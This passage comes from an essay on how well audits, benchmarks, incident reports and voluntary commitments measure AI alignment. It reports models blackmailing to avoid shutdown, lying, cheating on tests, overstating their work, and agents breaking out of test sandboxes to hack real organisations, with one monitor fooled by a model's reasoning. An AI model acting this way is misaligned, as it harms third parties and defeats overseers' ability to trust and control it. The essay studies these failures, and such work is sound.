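4. A separate model, the *judge*, reads the whole record and grades the target's conduct.
5. Researchers combine the grades from many scenarios into a score.

Unlike a fixed list of questions, the auditor can follow up when the target gives an evasive answer. But a dangerous tendency affects the score only if every stage works. Suppose the scenarios cover 80% of dangerous tendencies, the auditor draws out 70% of those, the target fails to detect the test in 80% of these cases, and the judge flags 90% of the resulting misbehaviour. The audit would then detect only about 40% of dangerous tendencies. As calculated earlier, passing a test this weak raises an assessor's confidence only from 70% to about 79%.

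### What the optimists claimed

Leike had reason to worry in early 2025. Developers were relying more on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and some theories predicted that this would produce deceptive agents with goals of their own. Several early models trained this way behaved badly. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of the models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote an internal memo about his concerns and now says the memo did not age well.

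Audit results improved greatly over the next six months. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the company's models from May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Results on fixed tests and users' impressions were consistent with the audits. The largest change was in *agentic misalignment*, a category that includes blackmail by a model acting on its own. Anthropic created training material to address this, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the measured rate was "essentially 0". Leike's main lesson was that simple interventions work very well.

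Leike drew a limited conclusion from this. He describes today's alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what current models do. Once models act in ways their developers cannot follow, improving a score would mean optimising for a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Leike calls this the hard problem and says it remains unsolved. He hopes that people will not have to solve it alone, and will need only to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust to do it well. That model could then work on systems beyond human understanding.

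In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who previously worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argues that models learn what is good and bad from human writing, and that training easily pushes them towards the good. He cites an experiment by the testing organisation Apollo Research in which a simulated trading agent used inside information and then covered it up. The rate of such conduct fell almost to zero when the agent's instructions strongly discouraged it and rose almost to 100% when they encouraged it. He infers that the agent was trying to please managers whose wishes were ambiguous. He also cites a study in which training against a lie detector cut a model's lies from 25% to 5%.

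Garriga-Alonso anticipates the objection that models have behaved well only because they are too weak to seize power. He replies that they are also too weak to hide such a plan in their written reasoning, and that nobody has seen one there. He says he is "not fully convinced" of his own thesis and still recommends the obvious precautions. But Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

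Transformer also reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He had found current models better aligned than he expected. He was also hopeful about methods in which weaker but trusted models help people oversee stronger ones.

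Of these three, only Garriga-Alonso came close to a declaration of success, and his departure was a stand-down by one person. Leike reported progress on a measure and said that the work must continue. Dalrymple greatly revised his estimate, but a risk of at least one in 20 is far above the negligible risk that Convergence Analysis requires for existential security.

### What safety benchmarks measure

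A safety score can improve simply because models have become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared many models' results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) with their general capability, and found that many of the safety scores closely tracked capability. A developer could therefore present a more capable model's higher score as progress on safety. Such a test may still be useful, since a model that understands instructions better will probably cause fewer accidents. But the same ability would make a hostile model more dangerous, so the score cannot show that safety is keeping up with capability.

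This objection applies less to Leike's figures than to most. Greater capability alone probably does not explain the improvement, because the models that worried him in early 2025 were also highly capable, and agentic misalignment fell after training designed to reduce it.

Other faults are common in safety benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 (81%) test only for risks that researchers have already defined. A typical example is a fixed set of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Another 33 test for new forms of risks that researchers partly understand, and only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and just 36 distinguish harms by severity.

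The reviewers also object to treating a failure rate in a test as the probability of harm in use. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. In one set of tests, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a sample of real conversations, these topics made up about 0.05% and 5.9% of queries. By this formula, the model would answer a harmful request about self-harm in about one of every 90,000 queries, and a harmful request for sexual content in about one of every 110. (The reviewers' table gives a lower rate for sexual content, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The second rate is about 800 times the first, compared with a sevenfold difference in the test failure rates.

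Even the people who build safety benchmarks may not rely on them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five such developers between November 2025 and January 2026. None described using published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied instead on user logs, feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Only one regularly updated his benchmark. He gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because models soon learn from any prompts he publishes. Another feared that benchmarks could give model developers "a false sense" of safety.

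Five people, found largely through the researchers' own contacts, cannot represent the field. They worked on subjects such as bias and mental health, not on models that deceive their developers. Automated audits avoid some of the problems they described, because an auditor can vary its approach with each conversation. But researchers still decide which scenarios to explore and which behaviour counts as misconduct, so audits are also better at finding failures that somebody has already imagined than ones nobody has.

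Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. It adds that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its specific capabilities.

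Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a person in crisis. Anthropic advises testers to also measure how often a model rejects harmless requests, and to use longer conversations, since a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. It also wants them to check AI judges against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document their settings so that others can reproduce the results. Reproducibility matters because developers still do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

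### What happens when researchers optimise the scores

Even a well-designed score can lose its value once developers train models to improve it. Anthropic found a category in which its models did badly, made training material for it and saw the measured rate fall to almost nothing. The models may have become less inclined to harm people for their own ends, or they may have learned mainly how to behave in scenarios of that type. Researchers can't tell which from the score for that category, so they have to look at tests that played no part in the training.

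In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is measured). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the smaller model for about half an hour, checked the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again.

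To prevent gaming, the researchers kept the test questions hidden from the agents and had another AI model check the agents' code for forbidden shortcuts. The overall score was the geometric mean of the progress on each benchmark, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one of them. A method that closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

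For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The researchers then ran automated audits with Petri, an open-source tool, only as a final check. Behaviour improved in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that training against safety scores can produce improvements beyond the tests used, at least for failures that developers already know how to measure.

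The improvement depended on using several different tests, and when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. A low rate in one category is therefore weak evidence of alignment as a whole if developers have trained specifically for that category. Leike's wider evidence, from many audit scenarios and other tests, is more informative than his figure of "essentially 0".

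Optimisation also inflated the best scores. The agents beat experienced human researchers' best ideas on all seven kinds of misbehaviour for which people had submitted proposals. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score contained a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. This is the regressional Goodhart effect described earlier, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge the bias.

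The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10 it imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as their result. However, these are only the cases they caught, and they say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

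In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 raised the audit score of an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 to 65% within about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. This early version had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The released version, after full training, scored 72%. The agent was optimising for the audit itself, so the audit could no longer serve as an independent check. The result might mean that alignment takes surprisingly little time and data, but it might also mean that the score misses much of what full training adds.

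Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes them slow and expensive to study. Without a test for a failure, the automated researchers have nothing to optimise for. The paper's title accordingly refers to "well-characterized" failures. The version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which a hurried reader could mistake for a claim that alignment is solved.

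### Whether models behave the same outside tests

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem for every kind of behavioural test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. A test that finds no misbehaviour is weaker evidence if the model may have identified what the testers were looking for, although the increase doesn't show that the model behaved worse when it detected no test.

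Leike has some evidence that awareness of being tested did not produce Anthropic's good scores. The company estimated the effect of this awareness by examining the models' internal workings as well as their answers. While developing Opus 4.5, it also found and removed training data that had made the model much more aware of tests. If awareness had been the main reason for the good scores, the model should have done worse afterwards, but it ended up much less aware and much less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that awareness has a minor effect compared with the year's progress. Anthropic was also improving the model in other ways, so this was not a clean experiment. Leike does not extend his conclusion to other companies' models.

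The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of how the same models might behave while helping with safety work inside an AI company. In such simulations, an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason before answering, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. That supports Leike's account. But when testers asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, Opus 4.5 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5. A model can therefore mention tests less often without being worse at recognising them.

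OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares tests with real use for models that often engage in "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how they are being tested or scored). To OpenAI's surprise, these models heeded warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were still useful for choosing between models. However, the best of several models may not be safe enough.

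In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, reports that AI models behaved much worse in his own work than he had expected from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that the company publishes with its models. He gave long, difficult projects mainly to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated without making this clear. If he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not.

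Greenblatt offers several explanations for the gap. His projects are harder and less closely supervised than most people's, and Anthropic may have fitted its models too closely to its own metrics. Commercial incentives to understate problems may also have contributed. His evidence comes mostly from personal experience, and he sees no sign of deliberate sabotage or coherent hostile goals. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but he expects similar problems to persist in work that even experts find hard to check.

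In his experience with AI reviewers, models sometimes described their work so convincingly that another model believed they had succeeded when they had not. Runs that involved cheating could look better to a reviewer while achieving less. Reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it. The judge in an automated audit may well have the same weakness, especially when the misconduct is making bad work look good.

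Anthropic does not treat its tests as conclusive. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, calls unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely" in the models it covers. The report bases this judgement on Anthropic's alignment assessment, its experience with earlier models and an examination of how it trained the current ones, though these kinds of evidence may share blind spots. The report also lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed unauthorised actions by its models on real computer systems partly to two alignment problems that earlier system cards had described.

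### Whether the hard problems have arrived yet

The critics disagree more deeply with the optimists about future models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, made this case in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), about two months before Leike's essay. He agrees that most current models are quite well aligned, but says that solving alignment might be only as hard as building a steam engine or as hard as the Apollo programme. He expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away faults they can easily detect. He thinks progress so far does little to rule out the harder case, because developers have mostly met the easy versions of each problem.

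In early 2024, Hubinger identified three possible sources of catastrophic misalignment. The first was that learning to predict human text would by itself produce a misaligned model. He put a 5–10% chance on this and has since lowered it to 1–5%. He put a 10–15% chance on reinforcement learning bringing out a misaligned character that the model had learned from its training text. Developers have seen this happen, but the models were easy to catch because they stated their bad intentions in their written reasoning.

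Hubinger was most worried about training models to pursue goals over long periods, to which he gave 20–25%. For example, a model that learns to run a business for months would be rewarded for gaining resources and influence. Enough of this training might produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. That agent would have a reason to act aligned during training, to keep its developers from changing those goals. Further training would then reward its good behaviour and leave the goals intact. He wrote in 2025 that developers had not yet done enough of this training to find out whether he was right.

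Critics take this argument too far if they count every good result as only easy progress, because then no evidence could reassure them. Hubinger avoids this by lowering his first estimate when the evidence turned out well, and by proposing experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned in realistic ways. If developers train models extensively on long projects and find no hidden goals using methods that have caught deliberately planted ones, his largest concern should shrink too.

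Garriga-Alonso's best reply is that models' written reasoning is mostly honest and has never revealed a plan to take over the world. Hubinger's account is compatible with this, because he expects models to get better at hiding their aims as they grow more capable, and he points to their growing ability to recognise tests. They therefore disagree mainly about how long readable reasoning will remain a reliable guide, which scores from current models cannot settle.

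Leike replies that people need only align a human-level AI researcher, whose work they can still check. Hubinger calls handing the hard research to such a system a very good plan, but says people must keep working on the hard problems too, because the automated researcher itself has to be aligned and there may not be enough time to leave everything to it. Chen and colleagues' study shows that AI agents can already do useful alignment research when a benchmark defines success. Leike admits that Anthropic has made little progress on hard tasks that lack such clear measures, and Greenblatt finds current models least trustworthy on those same tasks.

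Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, takes a middle position in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). The graphs, which illustrate his intuitions and do not plot data, show capability rising exponentially while alignment also improves, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model misbehaves in one task in 1,000 instead of one in 100, but people give it a million tasks instead of 10,000, incidents rise from 100 to 1,000. Each incident may also do more harm if people trust the model with more important work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Mythos*, repeats a similar point from Anthropic, that its Mythos model could be both its most aligned so far and the one whose alignment failures were most dangerous.

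Barak also makes one of the better arguments for optimism. He believes models have already passed the point at which people alone could supervise them reliably and at scale, yet alignment has continued to improve. This is possible because models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use them to monitor one another. If that changed, he warns, even measuring alignment would become hard. His last graph concerns society, which he thinks is neither ready for AI nor getting ready.

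### A release that OpenAI's tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests (Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The decision is evidence against the view that developers test their models only to produce reassuring numbers. However, it followed a summer of serious AI incidents, which may have made OpenAI more willing than usual to act on a bad result.

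OpenAI did not need a complete measure of alignment to make this decision, since failing even a weak test can be good evidence of danger. In its system cards for GPT-6.2, OpenAI has since described tests for much the same fault, including whether agents bypass explicit denials or attack systems outside their authorised task. A good result on those tests would be weaker evidence of safety than the earlier failure was of danger, because OpenAI already knew about the fault and had good reason to train the later model against it.

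## AI incidents of 2026 that were discovered late

In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that their AI agents had accessed other organisations' computer systems without permission. Many of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability that were supposed to stay inside a practice network, and most went unnoticed for weeks or months. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after that summer. The public had heard of none of the incidents until the middle of July. The lack of earlier reports was weak evidence of safety, because it was mainly due to how few people were checking.

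The table separates the date of each event from the date when someone found out, as far as the companies have disclosed it.

| Incident | When it happened | When anyone knew |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks an outside organisation | January | August (Anthropic); public on 9 September |
| Three other Claude models attack three organisations | From April | 24 July (Anthropic); public on 30 July |
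| OpenAI agents hack RubyGems, a service for sharing software | May | OpenAI's date unknown; public by September |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Probably late July (Google); public on 18 September |
| OpenAI agents access a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme | June | August (OpenAI); public in September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) |

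The Hugging Face attack came to light fastest because the victim detected it. Hugging Face disclosed a breach within days, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a hack that lasted several days. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Despite the attack's scale, OpenAI took a week after it ended to link it to its own agents.

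### How Anthropic found its incidents

OpenAI published its findings on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July staff began reviewing transcripts (the full records of what a model did in each test run) and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had found three incidents. On 27 July they informed Irregular, the security company that had built the tests, and tried to contact the three affected organisations.

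The review covered 141,006 runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of these runs involved Opus 4.7, which attacked the same target each time, one involved Mythos 5, and one involved an unreleased research model. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. PyPI, a public repository of Python software, did automatically remove a malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. The removal took less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed the package, and apparently the removal did not lead anyone to trace it to Mythos 5.

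Evidence of the break-ins sat in Anthropic's files for up to three months because nobody had searched for it. Once Anthropic looked, it found the break-ins in a day. Anthropic concedes that live monitoring would have helped to expose the problem sooner. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time for such monitoring.

The first count was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the July search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model tried to abandon its task eight times before attacking the outside system. An alarm for models that repeatedly try to quit might have caught the incident in January. Anthropic disclosed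 it on 9 September, bringing the total to four incidents and seven runs.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

That result is somewhat reassuring, but even a very large search can miss most incidents if the reviewer misjudges what it reads. Anthropic ran a separate AI monitor, meant to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, on the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning, which described everything as a simulation. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. The large search found the Mythos 5 incident, but the search's designers already knew about it. Planting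 unfamiliar incidents among the transcripts would be a better test.

A negative finding also needs careful wording. METR (2026) wrote that, after an initial scan of its own tests, it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a fuller update. This wording makes clear that METR had looked but had not yet finished.

### When Google and OpenAI knew

Gemini entered the three companies' systems in May, during tests that Irregular ran. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July. Anthropic had informed Irregular of the fault on 27 July, so Google probably learned of the break-ins in the last days of July, about seven weeks before the public did, unless its own staff had spotted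 them earlier.

Google had decided that the incidents did not warrant an announcement. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports Google's reasons, which were that Gemini had stopped once it recognised that the systems were real and that the companies had suffered no harm. Google also argues in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) that its safety checks had worked as intended. These reasons may be sincere, but a developer that publishes only the incidents it considers harmful withholds the near misses. NASA's eroded O-rings were also near misses, and they were better evidence about the Shuttle's safety than the safe landings.

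OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and several other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. In the Medicare case, OpenAI itself did not know about the incident for about two months.

### The chance of hearing nothing

Suppose that k incidents occur and that someone notices each one with probability d, independently of the others. The chance of hearing of none is then:

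P(no reports) = (1 − d)^k

If five incidents have occurred and each has a 10% chance of being noticed, the chance that none is noticed is 59%. If each has a 50% chance of being noticed, it falls to 3%. An absence of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety unless monitoring is good. An assessor who is 70% confident that there have been no incidents, and thinks there have been five otherwise, should become about 80% confident after hearing of none if the chance of noticing each is 10%, and about 99% confident if it is 50%.

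Five of the six entries in the table happened at least partly before July, and none of them was public by the end of June. If each had had a 50% chance of becoming public by then, there would have been only about a 3% chance that none did, so the real chance for each was probably much lower than 50%. This inference is rough, because the later incidents had less time to become public and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

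The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, and those of 2026 were not. Irregular confirmed that the breaches at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in its tests were all part of the same issue. Incidents that share a cause tend to be found or missed together. In the extreme case, five incidents are no easier to notice than one, so with d at 50% the chance of noticing none of them is 50% instead of 3%. Reports of such incidents also tend to arrive in a cluster, as they did after 21 July.

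d is smaller for the public than for a developer, because the public hears of an incident only if someone notices that something happened, recognises that an AI agent did it, and publishes the fact. PyPI's software got no further than the first stage, and Google stopped before publishing. If the chances of passing the three stages are 50%, 80% and 50%, the public hears of 20% of incidents, and the chance that it hears of none out of five is about one in three.

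### Why more reports can mean better monitoring

The expected number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people notice. If people notice 5% of 100 incidents one year and half of 60 incidents the next, reports rise from five to 30 while incidents fall by 40%. A company that punished its staff for the increase would discourage them from looking for incidents.

Monitoring and disclosure both increased in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's search grew from 141,006 transcripts to 481 million. On 16 September, OpenAI announced that it would investigate and report misalignment, and disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior", according to Mother Jones. The magazine also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had got around monitors or other safeguards. Most are not public and are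 not known to have caused tangible harm. If the companies published even 1% of them, the number of reported incidents would rise sharply, whether or not the models were behaving worse.

Databases can distort the trend further. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* dates the PyPI attack to 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed it. A chart of such dates would make the spring look safer than the summer, although some of the attacks happened in the spring. Totals also depend on what a database counts as one incident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* groups into one entry what Anthropic at first counted as three incidents and six runs.

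Researchers can check whether behaviour is changing by giving successive models the same test. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes one in which Anthropic left weaknesses in a practice environment to see whether its models would exploit them. Mythos 5 misused the credentials or files it found in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and four newer models in between 0.6% and 1.6%. The true rate of such misconduct may therefore have been falling while the number of reports rose.

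The drop is too large to dismiss, but some of it may reflect evaluation awareness. The newer models' outputs mentioned a possible test in 43–67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The researchers do not know whether this awareness or training explains the newer models' restraint. Barak's point about scale also applies, since companies may run many more agents.

### What the system cards had said

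Anthropic's system cards had not claimed that its models were free of the faults the review found. The company identifies two: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Earlier cards had reported milder forms of both. For example, Fable 5, which shares a system card with Mythos 5, had rationalised joining in price-fixing in a simulated business after calling it unethical. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had searched for users' credentials.

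The cards and the review therefore agree about the kind of fault but differ over how serious it was. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, and almost never reconsidered this. Mythos 5 had scored about as well as Mythos Preview in alignment tests before its release. When researchers later recreated the conditions of its attack, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The scores may well have been accurate for the situations tested, but anyone who used them to predict how Mythos 5 would behave in this one was badly misled.

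Anthropic had one faint warning. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks where the right response was to accept a legitimate obstacle and stop. The version trained without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls removing the tasks a mistake. A small drop in a score is hard to distinguish from noise, so developers making a close decision will tend to favour an obvious gain in usability.

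According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic rated the overall risk of Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible" in a February report that also mentioned unauthorised emails and an aggressive pursuit of authentication tokens. METR (2026) reviewed the report and disagreed mainly about how readily the alignment assessment would reveal a problem. Neither Anthropic nor METR knew that an early version of the model had attacked a real organisation the month before.

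In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out another late discovery in the same document. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, and it retroactively worsened a rating for chemical and biological risks.

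Outside reviewers can miss whatever the developer has missed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR's separate investigation of the hacking incidents has much wider access, including to staff and to transcripts from other periods, and was to run for at least eight weeks from September. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* shows that METR's report of 5 November, on the pace of Anthropic's research, is not the result of that investigation.

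### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test. The models had been told they were offline when they were not, so treating real systems as simulated seemed reasonable. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped once it identified its target as real.

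By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a security failure and two alignment problems, and on 9 September it withdrew its claim about what the models had believed. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop had been encouraging, but it usually carried on with the attack when researchers reran it, so that decision may have been luck.

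The operational reading is still partly right. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been properly sealed. But sealing them would have prevented the damage without changing the model, much as spraying kept malaria down in Sri Lanka without changing the conditions that let it spread. Without an incident, nobody would have had to explain the misconduct either.

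Google's account of Gemini resembles Anthropic's first account of Claude. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, says Gemini believed the real websites were part of its test and that it stopped in all three cases. She may be right, but Anthropic abandoned a similar claim after six weeks of experiments, so Google would need comparable experiments to make its account convincing.

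Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, objects that developers had switched off the safeguards. He compares most of the worrying incidents to crash tests of cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes, which would record many fatal injuries without showing that cars are inherently unsafe. This is a good argument about the products on sale, because Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

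It is a weaker argument about alignment. The models had kept their ordinary safety training, and the missing safeguards were external filters that would have stopped a badly behaved model without improving its alignment. But the safeguard that blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding tool would have stopped only 7% of the research model's actions, compared with 66% of Mythos 5's. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in a separate incident during the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, Mythos 5 continued even when told that its target was a real person unconnected with the test.

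Hanania also argues that the risks of a new technology usually become apparent quickly, as they did with cars, railways and aircraft. But a break-in by an AI agent, unlike a car crash, may go unnoticed by both the victim and the agent's developer. He published his essay on 8 September, the day before Anthropic disclosed the January attack.

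## Safety commitments and government testing of AI models

Developers found most of the 2026 incidents in their own records, often months after they happened, and decided for themselves what to publish. Governments have sought firmer assurance by asking developers to sign safety commitments and by running institutes that test models. Officials can easily count signatures and tested models, but neither count measures how safe the models are.

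### From a signature to a lower risk

A commitment lowers risk only if developers sign it, turn it into company policy and follow that policy, and the policy works. Suppose a measure would halve some risk if every developer carried it out. If 80% of developers sign, three-quarters of those make the measure company policy and half of those follow the policy, then 30% of developers carry it out and the risk falls by about 15%, assuming all developers contribute equally to the risk. The commitment may have caused only part of that reduction, because some developers would have done the same without signing.

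The White House obtained the first major set of commitments in 2023. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple joined a year later. Their eight promises included testing models for dangerous capabilities, reporting publicly on safety and protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

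The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft, and some signatories mostly don't develop models. The 17% is therefore poor evidence of how well companies guard their weights, but better evidence that outsiders could not tell. The White House had set up no mechanism to monitor the companies.

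Even a perfect score would not have meant much lower risk. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could sign without having any models in scope. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. One indicator is whether the company advances AI safety research, which a modest research programme would presumably satisfy. Another is whether it reports its safety evaluations, which it could do even if the results were bad.

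Agents from OpenAI, the top scorer, attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. This suggests that a company can keep most of its 2023 promises and still have the kind of failure that people now worry about. It does not refute the scores, which predate the attack. One would also expect more serious incidents among the six highest scorers, because they include the companies with the most capable models.

### Seoul and the pause pledge

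Companies signed more ambitious commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. However, each company chose its own thresholds.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six systems of AI governance on six criteria, such as accountability and resilience. He judges voluntary commitments, including those from Seoul, to be failing on four criteria, the worst result of any system. Developers define what safety means, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. These are one person's ratings, and Rost acknowledges that the companies have built more safety infrastructure than any law required. But he points out that no outside body could demand a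 justification when Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025 in ways that some observers considered a weakening.

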